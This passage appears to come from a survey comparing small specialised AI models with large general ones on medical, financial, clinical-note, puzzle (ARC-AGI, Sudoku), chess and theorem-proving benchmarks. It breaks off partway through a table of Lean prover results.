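VibeThinker-3B was furthest behind Gemini 3 Pro on GPQA-Diamond, whose science questions depend on stored knowledge. Medicine and finance also depend on such knowledge, so several companies have trained models on text from these fields. General models soon overtook these specialised models on exam questions, but small fine-tuned models have done well at finding and labelling information in documents.

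### Medprompt and Med-PaLM 2

MedQA has 1,273 test questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, each with four options. Google's Med-PaLM 2, a version of PaLM 2 fine-tuned on medical questions, scored 86.5%. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five ordinary examples in its prompt. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% by prompting alone. Its lead over Med-PaLM 2 is nearly three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

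The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, called their method Medprompt. It begins by finding solved examples that resemble the new question. A separate model turns each question in the training set into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. If *v* is the embedding of a training question and *w* that of the new one, the distance between them is

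1 − (*v* · *w*) / (|*v*| |*w*|),

which is zero when the two point in the same direction. The five nearest training questions go into the prompt.

GPT-4 itself writes the second part, a chain of thought for each example. For Google's Med-PaLM models, clinicians had written the reasoning. In one question, a marathon runner has rib pain and trouble breathing out at the fourth and fifth ribs, and the solver must choose the muscle that could help correct it. The clinicians wrote little more than that the pectoralis minor is the only option attached to those ribs. GPT-4 named the muscle that normally does the work, noted that it was not among the options, and explained how the pectoralis minor could pull the ribs down. Nori and colleagues discarded any example that GPT-4 answered incorrectly. With five fixed examples and no voting, GPT-4 scored 86.9% using its own explanations and 83.8% using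 the clinicians'.

Finally, GPT-4 answers the question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the most common answer becomes the final one. Language models tend to favour options in certain positions, such as the first, and shuffling cancels out this bias.

Adding solved examples raised the MedQA score by 2.2 points, chains of thought by 3.4 and the shuffled vote by 2.2. These figures depend partly on the order in which Nori and colleagues added the parts. Using 20 examples and 11 votes added only another 0.4 points.

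Med-PaLM 2 was specialised but not small. Google did not publish the size of PaLM 2, but the first Med-PaLM had 540 billion parameters. The result is therefore weak evidence about small models. It also doesn't show that medical training data is unnecessary, because Medprompt took its examples from the benchmark's own training questions. Nobody tried Medprompt on Med-PaLM 2, and Nori and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning and prompting might work better together.

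Extra test-time compute doesn't explain GPT-4's lead, since Med-PaLM 2 used up to 44 model calls per question and Medprompt used five. GPT-4 with Medprompt also beat Med-PaLM 2 on seven of eight other sets of medical questions and tied on the other, though one of the wins was by only one question in 500. Only Medprompt's examples are medical. The method raised GPT-4's scores by 7.3 points on average in other subjects, including law, accounting and philosophy, and by 7.1 points in medicine.

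Reasoning models soon made most of Medprompt unnecessary. In *From Medprompt to o1*, Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview the MedQA questions with a plain prompt, and it scored 96.0%. Putting five examples in the prompt lowered its score. Voting still helped on every test, but it required several long chains of thought for each question.

Either model could have seen MedQA questions in training. To check, the researchers used 275 Japanese-language questions from Japan's national medical exam of February 2024, which took place after o1-preview's training data ended. o1-preview scored 98.2%, and a version of GPT-4 with Medprompt scored 92.7%. The pass mark is about 80%.

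### BloombergGPT and GPT-4

The financial data company Bloomberg trained a language model from scratch. *BloombergGPT* (Wu, İrsoy and colleagues, 2023) describes a model with 50 billion parameters and a training corpus of 363 billion tokens of financial text, such as news and company filings, and 345 billion tokens of general text. Bloomberg uses language models mostly for finance, but it also wanted this one to handle other tasks.

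BloombergGPT appeared in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (Li, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compared the two with each other and with small models, each fine-tuned for one task. The question-answering rows give the percentage of right answers. The other rows give the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's findings that are correct with the share of the correct items it finds.

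| Task | BloombergGPT | GPT-4 | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of news sentences | 51 | 86 | 84 |
| Sentiment towards a named company or topic | 75.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
| Classifying commodity headlines | 82.2 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Finding names in financial agreements | 60.8 | 56.7 | 82.7 |
| Finding relations between names in filings | – | 46.9 | 56.3 |
| Calculating from financial reports (FinQA) | – | 78.0 | 68.9 |
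| The same over several questions (ConvFinQA) | 43.4 | 76.5 | 61.2 |

GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT on four of the five tasks that both were tested on, and by 33 points on the one that needed the most reasoning. BloombergGPT beat BLOOM, a general model about three times its size with 176 billion parameters, on all five, so training on financial text more than made up for the difference in size. But it did not make up for the other improvements in GPT-4, whose size OpenAI has not published.

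The small models did best on tasks where the answer was a label or a piece of the text. On calculation tasks, GPT-4 beat them on ConvFinQA even without a chain of thought. On FinQA it only matched them without one, at 68.8%, but writing out its steps put it nine points ahead. Human experts scored 91%.

A conditional random field, a statistical method older and far simpler than a transformer, scored highest at finding names. It had been trained on agreements much like those in the test. When it was trained on general text instead, its score fell from 82.7 to 17.2, below the 36.1 that GPT-4 scored without any examples. A specialised system of this kind needs labelled data from nearly the same source as the documents it will process.

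### Reading hospital notes

Hospital notes are full of abbreviations, fragments and typing errors, and a model trained on the web has seen few such notes. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman et al., 2023) tested 12 models on three tasks that use them. In MedNLI, the model decides whether a statement follows from a sentence in a patient's record. In RadQA, it finds the passage in a radiology report that answers a doctor's question. In CLIP, it marks the sentences in a discharge summary that call for follow-up, such as an appointment or a change of medication.

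Lehman and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller models on labelled examples. They gave the two largest only a prompt, after trying 10 to 20 wordings. The RadQA column shows how often a model picked exactly the right passage, and the CLIP column shows F1 scores.

| Model | Parameters | Pre-training text | Method | MedNLI | RadQA | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 345 million | general | fine-tuned | 85.2 | 52.1 | 79.3 |
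| BioClinRoBERTa | 345 million | medical papers and hospital notes | fine-tuned | 90.0 | 60.4 | 80.5 |
| PubMedGPT | 2.7 billion | medical papers | fine-tuned | 87.0 | 51.2 | 81.9 |
| T5-XL | 3 billion | mostly general | fine-tuned | 86.9 | 56.8 | 78.0 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 11 billion | mostly general | prompted | 80.8 | 30.0 | 16.4 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | not published | prompted | 80.5 | 36.2 | 15.4 |

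BioClinRoBERTa beat GPT-3, a model 500 times its size, on all three tasks. Most of its lead came from fine-tuning on labelled examples. RoBERTa, which had no specialised medical pre-training, also beat GPT-3 on all three after fine-tuning. Pre-training on medical text added about 5 points on MedNLI, 8 on RadQA and 1 on CLIP.

When Lehman and colleagues cut the small clinical models' training data to 1%, GPT-3 overtook them only on RadQA, where 1% meant 49 questions. On CLIP, five labelled discharge summaries were enough for every fine-tuned model to beat GPT-3. GPT-3 did worse there partly because the task is hard to explain in a prompt, with vague categories such as "other appointment related instructions" and headings cut off from the text below them.

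Reading clinical notes and answering medical questions turned out to be different abilities. GatorTron, another clinical model with 345 million parameters, beat PubMedGPT on MedNLI and RadQA, which test understanding of clinical text, but scored ten points lower on licensing exam questions.

A small clinical model can also save enough to cover the cost of training it from scratch. Lehman and colleagues compared T5-XL with a clinical model a quarter of its size that did about as well. The smaller model would have to process about 40 billion tokens before its savings covered its pre-training. The University of Florida's health system records about 15 billion tokens of notes a year, so processing each new note once would take between two and three years to break even. A hospital with several uses for the model would break even sooner.

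GPT-3 is weak by present standards, so later comparisons matter more. *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations* (2025) compared prompted models, including GPT-4, with the best fine-tuned ones on 12 tests. The fine-tuned models did better on ten, with their largest leads in extraction and classification, while GPT-4 did better on medical question answering. Li, Chan and colleagues had found the same split between tasks in finance.

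Size still helps after fine-tuning. In *A Study of Large Language Models for Patient Information Extraction* (2025), researchers fine-tuned two GatorTron models in the same way, and the larger scored 0.895 at picking out clinical concepts while the smaller scored 0.865.

By late 2025 many small models could do this work from a prompt. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) compared 15 open models on medical reports from six clinical settings in several languages. The kind of report and the complexity of the information affected accuracy more than model size did, and small or medium models were usually good enough. Fine-tuning therefore no longer reliably improves results. *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026) fine-tuned ten models that a hospital could run on its own computers. Several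 weak ones improved, with Mistral Small's F1 score rising from 0.37 to 0.49, but all the Qwen models and several others got worse.

Specialised models have an advantage in hospital prediction tasks as well as in extraction. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained the Lang1 models, which have 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on 80 billion tokens of patient records from NYU Langone Health and 627 billion tokens from the internet. They tested the models on predictions that affect a hospital's costs and capacity, and measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a patient who will have some outcome above one who won't. General models used without modification scored 1.6 to 27 percentage points lower than smaller clinical models. Textbooks don't contain the statistical link between a patient's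 notes and later events at a particular hospital, so a model has to learn it from that hospital's records.

### Medical models since 2025

Models trained on medical text often do no better at medicine than general models of the same size. *BRIDGE* (2025), a benchmark of text from clinical practice, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts, and that larger models consistently beat smaller ones. The researchers attributed the medical models' weaker results partly to old base models and partly to training data that came mostly from published papers instead of patient records. Two newer open medical models, Google's MedGemma-27B and Baichuan-M2-32B, did better.

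MedGemma did less well in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), which tested models on 1,664 questions about the records of 183 patients who had breast cancer screening or treatment. Llama 3.1 70B, a general model from 2024, significantly outperformed it. Size mattered a great deal up to 30 billion parameters but made little difference beyond that, as a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model matched the best 70-billion-parameter models. Among the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the 7-billion-parameter one answered 50.4% of the questions correctly, the 32-billion one 92.7% and the 70-billion one 94.8%. The answers were all in the records, so the smallest model may have had as much trouble with Finnish as with medicine.

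Doctors more often meet specialised AI as finished products such as OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, which answer clinical questions with the help of medical literature. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models did better than both tools, although their makers present them as more dependable than a general chatbot. The version that later appeared in *Nature Medicine* used GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. On licensing exam questions, Gemini scored 97.4%, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. On HealthBench, which tests open-ended medical conversations, GPT scored 88.0% and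 the two clinical tools scored 62.6% and 61.3%. The general models also did better on questions from practising physicians.

That last result is in dispute. One of the journal's reviewers wrote in the published *Peer Review File* that the study's design had "fundamental flaws", but accepted that general models may well score higher on standard benchmarks. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), experts compared answers to real questions from clinicians, and OpenEvidence came first. Both results could be correct, because an exam question has one right option, whereas a doctor may also value a short answer with a reliable citation. Neither study measured patient outcomes, and Simon Spichak, a correspondent for the medical publisher JMIR, reports that there is little independent evidence on whether either kind of tool improves patients' health.

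### Two bits per parameter

Large models have an advantage on exam questions because they have more parameters in which to store facts. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much parameter capacity facts take up. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work, and trained models from scratch on their biographies. They chose the facts at random, so no model could guess them from general knowledge, and the researchers knew exactly how much information there was to learn.

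They measured the information in bits. A choice among *n* equally likely values carries log₂ *n* bits, so a university chosen from 300 carries about 8.2 bits and a birth date chosen from 67,200 carries about 16. The place of work adds nothing because the employer determines it. All the facts about one person total about 47 bits.

After enough training, models of many sizes and designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. They had learned the facts in a usable form, and could answer a question such as when someone was born instead of only reciting the biography. For a model with 3 billion parameters, this gives

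3 billion × 2 = 6 billion bits,

or 750 megabytes. That is enough for nearly 130 million of the invented people. A 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks.

Real models fall well short of this, because reaching 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter, so the 3-billion-parameter model would hold only 3 billion bits. A rare disease or an obscure regulation may appear far fewer than 100 times. When seven eighths of the training tokens were junk, a model that saw each useful fact 100 times stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as one trained without the junk. Marking the useful text with its source, such as a web address, raised that to half as much.

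Allen-Zhu and Li also tested two common ways of reducing the computation or memory a model needs. A mixture of experts that used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token had 1.3 times less capacity for knowledge, so knowledge depends mainly on total parameters, not active ones. Quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits, did no harm at 8 bits but reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter at 4 bits. A 3-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits to fit on a phone may therefore hold about 2 billion bits of knowledge.

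*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which infers the size of closed models from the facts they can recall, gives a wider estimate of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. It also cites a 2024 estimate that memorising every fact in the public database Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The invented biographies are far tidier than real knowledge, so the 2-bit figure is better for comparing models than for predicting what a particular model can recall. On any of these estimates, a trillion-parameter model can hold hundreds of times as many facts as one with 3 billion.

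### Search in place of memory

A model that can search the web does not have to store every fact it uses. In November 2026 the Japanese company Sakana AI released Namazu Small, a 30-billion-parameter model built for web research and for reading long documents. Sakana started from the base model of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano and did all further training itself. *Sakana Namazu Small* (Sakana AI, 2026) compares Namazu Small with NVIDIA's finished version of Nano and with the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Super.

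| Test | What it mainly requires | Nemotron 3 Nano (30 billion) | Nemotron 3 Super (120 billion) | Namazu Small (30 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | web search | 29.3 | 36.1 | 73.5 |
| DeepSearchQA | web search | 70.7 | 65.4 | 84.3 |
| SealQA | web search | 37.3 | 50.1 | 43.4 |
| HealthBench | web search | 47.5 | 53.7 | 40.6 |
| FaithEval | keeping to a given text | 51.2 | 59.1 | 78.3 |
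| SimpleQA Verified | memory | 9.1 | 18.1 | 6.8 |
| Japanese SimpleQA | memory | 9.2 | 24.9 | 8.0 |
| Japanese medical exam | memory | 88.0 | 95.2 | 92.0 |
| All 25 tests, average | | 50.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

On BrowseComp, which tests the ability to find facts through repeated searching, Namazu Small scored twice as high as a model four times its size. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions that it had to answer from memory, it scored 6.8 against the larger model's 18.1. Namazu Small shares a base model with NVIDIA's Nano, but Sakana's training raised its BrowseComp score 44 points above Nano's, while both SimpleQA scores were slightly lower. Further training can evidently improve searching without adding parameters, but it did not improve recall here.

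Search did not help on every test. Sakana grouped nine tests under web search, and Namazu Small beat Super on only five of them, two by less than a point. BrowseComp accounted for nearly four fifths of Small's lead in that group. On HealthBench, Small came last of the three models. Its advantage was more consistent on tests of working from documents and following instructions, where it won seven of eight, but it won only one of the eight knowledge tests.

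The models differ in training as well as size. Sakana trained its model for these uses, while NVIDIA built Super as a general model. A 120-billion-parameter model with Sakana's training would probably search at least as well and retain more information.

### Learning when to ask

Searching takes time and money, so a small model needs to distinguish a missing fact from a mistake. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, studied this with eight reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters. They stopped each model partway through a problem and had it continue eight times from there. If any continuation reached the right answer, they classed the difficulty as one of execution, which more thinking might resolve. If none did, they classed it as a gap in knowledge. This test is rough, because a model with a 10% chance of success on each continuation would fail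 all eight 43% of the time.

They then inserted one of three things into reasoning that had gone wrong: a prompt to reconsider, such as "Wait, let me double-check"; relevant information that did not give away the answer; or information from an unrelated problem. When the model lacked knowledge, relevant information helped far more than the prompt to reconsider, and unrelated information had almost no effect. Gaps in knowledge were much more common in science than in math. Smaller models had more of these gaps and were worse at using the missing fact once they had it.

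Lee and colleagues therefore trained a model, FlyBy-4B, to ask for help. It starts from Qwen3-4B and can send a question to one of three larger DeepSeek models in the middle of its reasoning. The most expensive option costs up to 55 times as much as the cheapest for a full-length reply. The larger model sees only the question, and a filter rejects questions that copy too much of the problem, so FlyBy-4B can't simply hand over its work. Fine-tuning taught it the format, using failed attempts that a single question had rescued. Reinforcement learning then taught it when asking was worth the money, with the reward

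*r* = 1 − λ*C* for a right answer, and 0 for a wrong one,

where *C* is the cost of the attempt relative to others at the same problem and λ sets how much cost matters. Wrong answers earn nothing however cheap they are, so the model can't gain by giving up early. In the end it learned to ask several cheap questions instead of one expensive one.

The test had 1,158 hard problems in math, science, medicine and general reasoning. FlyBy-4B's pass@8 was 46.0%, compared with 21.2% for Qwen3-4B and 41.6% for Qwen3-14B, and it cost 2.7 times less to run than Qwen3-14B, including the fees for its questions to larger models. An 8-billion-parameter version reached 51.8%. But on a single attempt, FlyBy-4B solved only 16.9%, slightly more than the 15.3% of Qwen3-8B. Its knowledge also came from models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which someone has to train and run, although it needs only a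 few short answers from them for each problem.

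## Grid puzzles and chess: small models trained for a single task

Medical exam questions favour models that can store many facts, but some grid puzzles need no facts beyond the puzzle itself. In 2025, a network with 7 million parameters beat DeepSeek-R1 on several sets of these puzzles, although DeepSeek-R1 has nearly 100,000 times as many parameters.

### ARC-AGI and Sudoku-Extreme

ARC-AGI is a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet started in 2019. Each puzzle has two or three pairs of small coloured grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new input. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the test with a puzzle whose inputs have two panels separated by a grey column. The output marks each position that is filled in both panels. For example, if the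 left panel's top row is filled, empty, filled and the right panel's is filled, filled, empty, only the first cell in the output's top row is marked. The solver gets two attempts, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, now calls the original set ARC-AGI-1. It released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. Both have public evaluation puzzles and a "semi-private" set that ARC Prize keeps off the internet so that developers can't train on it.

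Sudoku-Extreme comes from *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues at the Singapore company Sapient. It consists of 9-by-9 Sudoku puzzles that are very hard even for experienced players. Solving one by trial and error takes an average of 22 backtracks (undoing a guess that led to a contradiction), compared with 0.45 for a recent set of handmade puzzles. Models train on 1,000 of the puzzles and are scored on 423,000 others.

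### How the Tiny Recursive Model works

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, as a simpler version of Sapient's model. It writes no chain of thought. Instead, a single two-layer network repeatedly revises a draft answer, *y*, and an internal state, *z*, both of which are arrays of numbers covering the whole grid. The network updates *z* six times, each time from the puzzle, the current draft and the current *z*. It then updates the draft once, from *z* and the old draft. These seven passes make up one cycle. Each round has three cycles, and the model runs up to 16 rounds:

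7 × 3 × 16 = 336 passes.

With two layers per pass, that makes 672 layers in sequence. The repetition provides the serial computation that a language model gets from writing out its steps.

Training compares the draft with the right answer after every round and adjusts the network, so the network learns to improve whatever draft it has. The network also learns to estimate whether the draft is already right, which lets training move on to another puzzle early.

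The model is more accurate when it keeps its draft answer separate from its internal state. When Jolicoeur-Martineau had *z* hold both the answer and the working, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 87.4% to 71.9%. Using four layers with fewer repetitions also reduced accuracy, from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks overfit, memorising the few training puzzles instead of learning to solve new ones, but has no theory to confirm this.

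### A thousand copies of every puzzle

TRM gets most of its training data by altering puzzles. Swapping all the 3s and 7s in a Sudoku, for example, gives another valid puzzle. With 1,000 such shuffles of each puzzle, 1,000 examples become a million. For ARC-AGI, Jolicoeur-Martineau made 1,000 copies of each puzzle by rotating, reflecting and shifting the grids and swapping colours. The training data included the example pairs from the test puzzles, but not the answers the model had to give. At test time, TRM solved all 1,000 copies of a puzzle, and the most common answers counted as its attempts.

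A tiny network can therefore do a great deal of arithmetic. If a grid has 30 × 30 = 900 cells, solving one copy takes about

336 × 900 × 7 million × 2 ≈ 4.2 × 10^12 operations,

and 1,000 copies take about 4.2 × 10^15. DeepSeek-R1, with 37 billion active parameters, does less than a fifth of that to write 10,000 tokens.

The figure of 7 million parameters also excludes the codes that the model learns in training for the ARC-AGI puzzles. Each copy of each puzzle has its own code, a list of 512 numbers. With 960 puzzles and 1,000 copies of each, the codes contain about 490 million numbers in total, although the model uses only one code at a time.

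### Scores against the large models of 2025

The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved. The task in Maze-Hard is to find the shortest route through a 30-by-30 maze. "One pass" means a network that answers without revising.

| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Claude 3.7 | not published | 0.0 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 0.7 |
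| o3-mini (high) | not published | 0.0 | 0.0 | 34.5 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not published | – | – | 37.0 | 4.9 |
| Grok 4 | 1.7 trillion | – | – | 66.7 | 16.0 |
| One pass | 27 million | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.0 | 0.0 |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

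TRM beat most of the large models on ARC-AGI, but Grok 4 scored well above TRM. A custom system built on Grok 4 scored higher still, with 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1.

The ARC-AGI scores also come from different puzzles. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) notes that the small models' scores are for the public set and the large models' scores are for the semi-private set. When ARC Prize tested the Hierarchical Reasoning Model on the semi-private set, its ARC-AGI-1 score fell from about 41% to 32%. A similar drop would put TRM at about 36%, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

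The zero scores on Sudoku-Extreme show a limit on what these models could do through chain of thought. A large general model with access to a computer could still solve such puzzles by writing and running a short conventional program that solves any Sudoku by trial and error. *Generative Recursive Reasoning* uses the same scores as evidence that more parameters don't help, but it took them from the earlier papers, so the models tested date from early 2025.

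### Which parts did the work

Sapient's Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) has two networks, one for slow planning and one for fast detailed work, a design Wang and colleagues based on ideas about the brain. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* describes experiments that changed one part at a time and reports that the two-network design mattered little. An ordinary transformer of the same size, trained in the same way, came within about five points of HRM.

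Repeated revision mattered much more. One revision of the draft raised the score by 13 points over none, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of this benefit came from training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single round, even when both had to answer after one round. Altered copies of the puzzles were also essential, though 30 per puzzle worked almost as well as 1,000.

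When ARC Prize trained HRM only on the example pairs of the 400 evaluation puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles, HRM still scored 31%, down from 41%. It was therefore mostly learning the rules of the puzzles on the test, with limited help from others. When it answers, HRM receives only the new input and the puzzle's code, not the example pairs, so it must have learned in training which rule belongs to that code. This is legitimate because the answers stay hidden, but HRM can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on.

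TRM uses the same kind of codes. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of TRM's score to the altered copies and the vote over them. Recursion may not be necessary for this test. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small ordinary transformer that matched TRM on the public set after an hour and a half of training on one consumer graphics card.

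### Pathway's model and the general models of 2026

In August 2026, the American company Pathway released BDH-CQ, a small model it built with 150 million parameters that can attempt a new puzzle without further training. Engdahl and colleagues trained it on ARC-style puzzles, none of them from the evaluation set. At test time it reads the example pairs in order and stores what it needs in a memory, while its parameters stay fixed. It then revises an internal state several times before producing an answer. Pathway has kept the exact update rules and much of the training recipe secret.

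BDH-CQ solved 118 of the 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, or 29.5%. Each puzzle took about 0.85 seconds on an NVIDIA H200 processor, which costs $0.0007 at $3 an hour. Outside evaluators reproduced the score, although they are also co-authors of the paper.

How far BDH-CQ could extend a rule beyond its examples depended on the rule. When the examples showed two to four bars sorted by height, it sorted five bars almost perfectly, but got only 8 of 24 outputs right with seven bars and 1 of 24 with eight. In a repeat with 24 eight-bar puzzles, it solved none from short examples and 13 after one example with eight bars. By contrast, it extended lines to the edge of the grid without error at more than twice the distances shown in the examples.

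The next table compares costs on ARC-AGI-1. BDH-CQ and Vakde's transformer ran on the public set, and the others on the semi-private one.

| Model | Score | Cost per puzzle | What the cost covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM (2025) | 32% | $1.48 | training and answering |
| Vakde's transformer | 44% | $0.0017 | training and answering |
| BDH-CQ | 29.5% | $0.0007 | answering |
| GPT 5.6 Luna (low) | 34.2% | $0.008 | OpenAI's price |
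| DeepSeek V4 Flash (max) | 89.0% | $0.02 | DeepSeek's price |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97–98% | $0.50–0.60 | developers' prices |

Pathway (2026) emphasises that BDH-CQ is 11 times cheaper than GPT 5.6 Luna but acknowledges that the costs are measured differently. Pathway's figure is the cost of renting hardware, while OpenAI's price also has to cover other expenses. Luna's lead of 4.7 points could be due to chance, since the semi-private set has only 100 puzzles.

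DeepSeek V4 Flash, a general model, is a more serious rival to BDH-CQ. It solves three times as many puzzles for about 29 times the cost, or two cents per puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*. The scores and costs for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro come from TechRadar's *Tiny 150M AI model runs 11X cheaper than ChatGPT*.

Small models have improved on ARC-AGI-2 as well. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.7% on the public leaderboard of that year's competition, far above TRM's 7.8%. But large models also did well within the competition's hardware limits. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, compressed a general Qwen model with 176 billion parameters to run on four modest processors without internet access. Several copies wrote and tested programs for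 each puzzle, and the system scored 87.2%. Frieder had trained the model further on its own work in this setting, so it was no longer purely general. The winner, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25% on the private leaderboard.

The newest general models compete on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games with no stated rules or goals. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September 2026, at a cost of $26,000. By December, Claude Fable 5.2 led under standard conditions with 81.2%, according to Faisal. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% under those conditions and 100% with software that let it carry its reasoning from one move to the next. TRM's method doesn't transfer directly to these games, because they provide no solved pairs of grids to train on.

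### Chess

Specialised chess programs have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026), an essay republished by O'Reilly, contrasts them with general chatbots. Stockfish runs on an ordinary computer and was beating some of the top grandmasters by 2014. ChatGPT and some of its competitors often broke the rules within a few moves. Rosenblat argues that this happens because most of a language model's parameters and training serve abilities that are useless in chess, even though the model may have seen countless games. Someone who runs their own model can also block illegal moves as it writes them, which a chatbot's interface usually doesn't allow.

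This is good evidence for specialised systems but weaker evidence for small models. Stockfish gets much of its strength from searching through possible moves and replies. AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, searches ahead too. The evidence about chatbots is informal, mostly online videos, and may not apply to the models of late 2026.

Rosenblat also used a home computer to train a language model with only 15 million parameters to play chess. It correctly predicted a human player's next move 27% of the time, compared with about 3% for random guessing among the roughly 30 legal moves in a typical position. But predicting human moves doesn't measure playing strength, and Rosenblat reports no games between this model and a large one.

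### When a single-task model is worth training

Grid puzzles and chess suit small models because they have exact rules and require no language and almost no outside facts, so limited capacity to store knowledge matters little. Training data is also easy to generate. A chess program can produce games by playing itself, and developers can turn one Sudoku into a thousand with a few changes that they know preserve the puzzle's logic. Few such changes exist for a hospital note, where swapping two words can alter the diagnosis.

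The main objection is that a model trained this way solves only one family of puzzles. The version of TRM that did best at Sudoku solved no mazes. DeepSeek V4 Flash can attempt any of these puzzles from a description and can also write code. Calling general models "untrained" may overstate the difference, since ARC-AGI's training puzzles are public and developers of general models may have used them.

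Defenders of small models reply that these models cost less. At the rates above, a million ARC-AGI-1 puzzles would cost $700 with BDH-CQ and $20,000 with DeepSeek V4 Flash, but BDH-CQ would get about 705,000 of them wrong. If a perfect checker could send those to V4 Flash, the total would be about $14,800, roughly a quarter less than using V4 Flash for every puzzle. Without a reliable way to spot BDH-CQ's errors, its low price is of little use to someone who needs correct answers.

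Small models lose their cost advantage when they have to be trained again for each new batch of puzzles. HRM cost $1.48 per puzzle in 2025, more than twice as much as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro a year later, and those two models each solved three times as many puzzles. TRM's run on ARC-AGI-2 cost $252, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*. That works out to $2.10 for each of the 120 public evaluation puzzles, and TRM scored 7.8%. V4 Flash scored 61.4% on the semi-private set at four cents per puzzle.

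The argument is much stronger when a model trained once can be used on any number of puzzles. TRM generally took less than 36 hours to train on Sudoku with a single processor, and could then solve new puzzles without further training. But conventional search programs already work extremely well for Sudoku and chess. A small single-task network is most useful where the same kind of problem comes up often, the answers are exact, and nobody has written a good program to solve it.

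## Long and open-ended work in 2026

A computer can check a finished Sudoku instantly, but much paid work takes hours, involves several pieces of software and ends in something that only an experienced person can judge, such as an architectural drawing. Models now do some of this work as agents, repeatedly running commands, reading the results and choosing what to do next. Mathematical proofs fall between puzzles and paid work, because a team of agents may take days to write one but a computer can still check it.

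### Small provers

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. Its compiler accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. When a model makes many attempts, the compiler identifies any correct one, so users can achieve the pass@32 score in practice, unlike on the AIME.

Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, described an 8-billion-parameter prover that scored higher than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 on MiniF2F. The 244 test problems in MiniF2F come from school competitions up to the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter version on PutnamBench, which has 644 problems from a university competition.

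| Prover | Parameters | MiniF2F, 32 attempts | MiniF2F, 8,192 attempts | PutnamBench problems solved, 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 7 billion | 75.6% | 82.0% | – |
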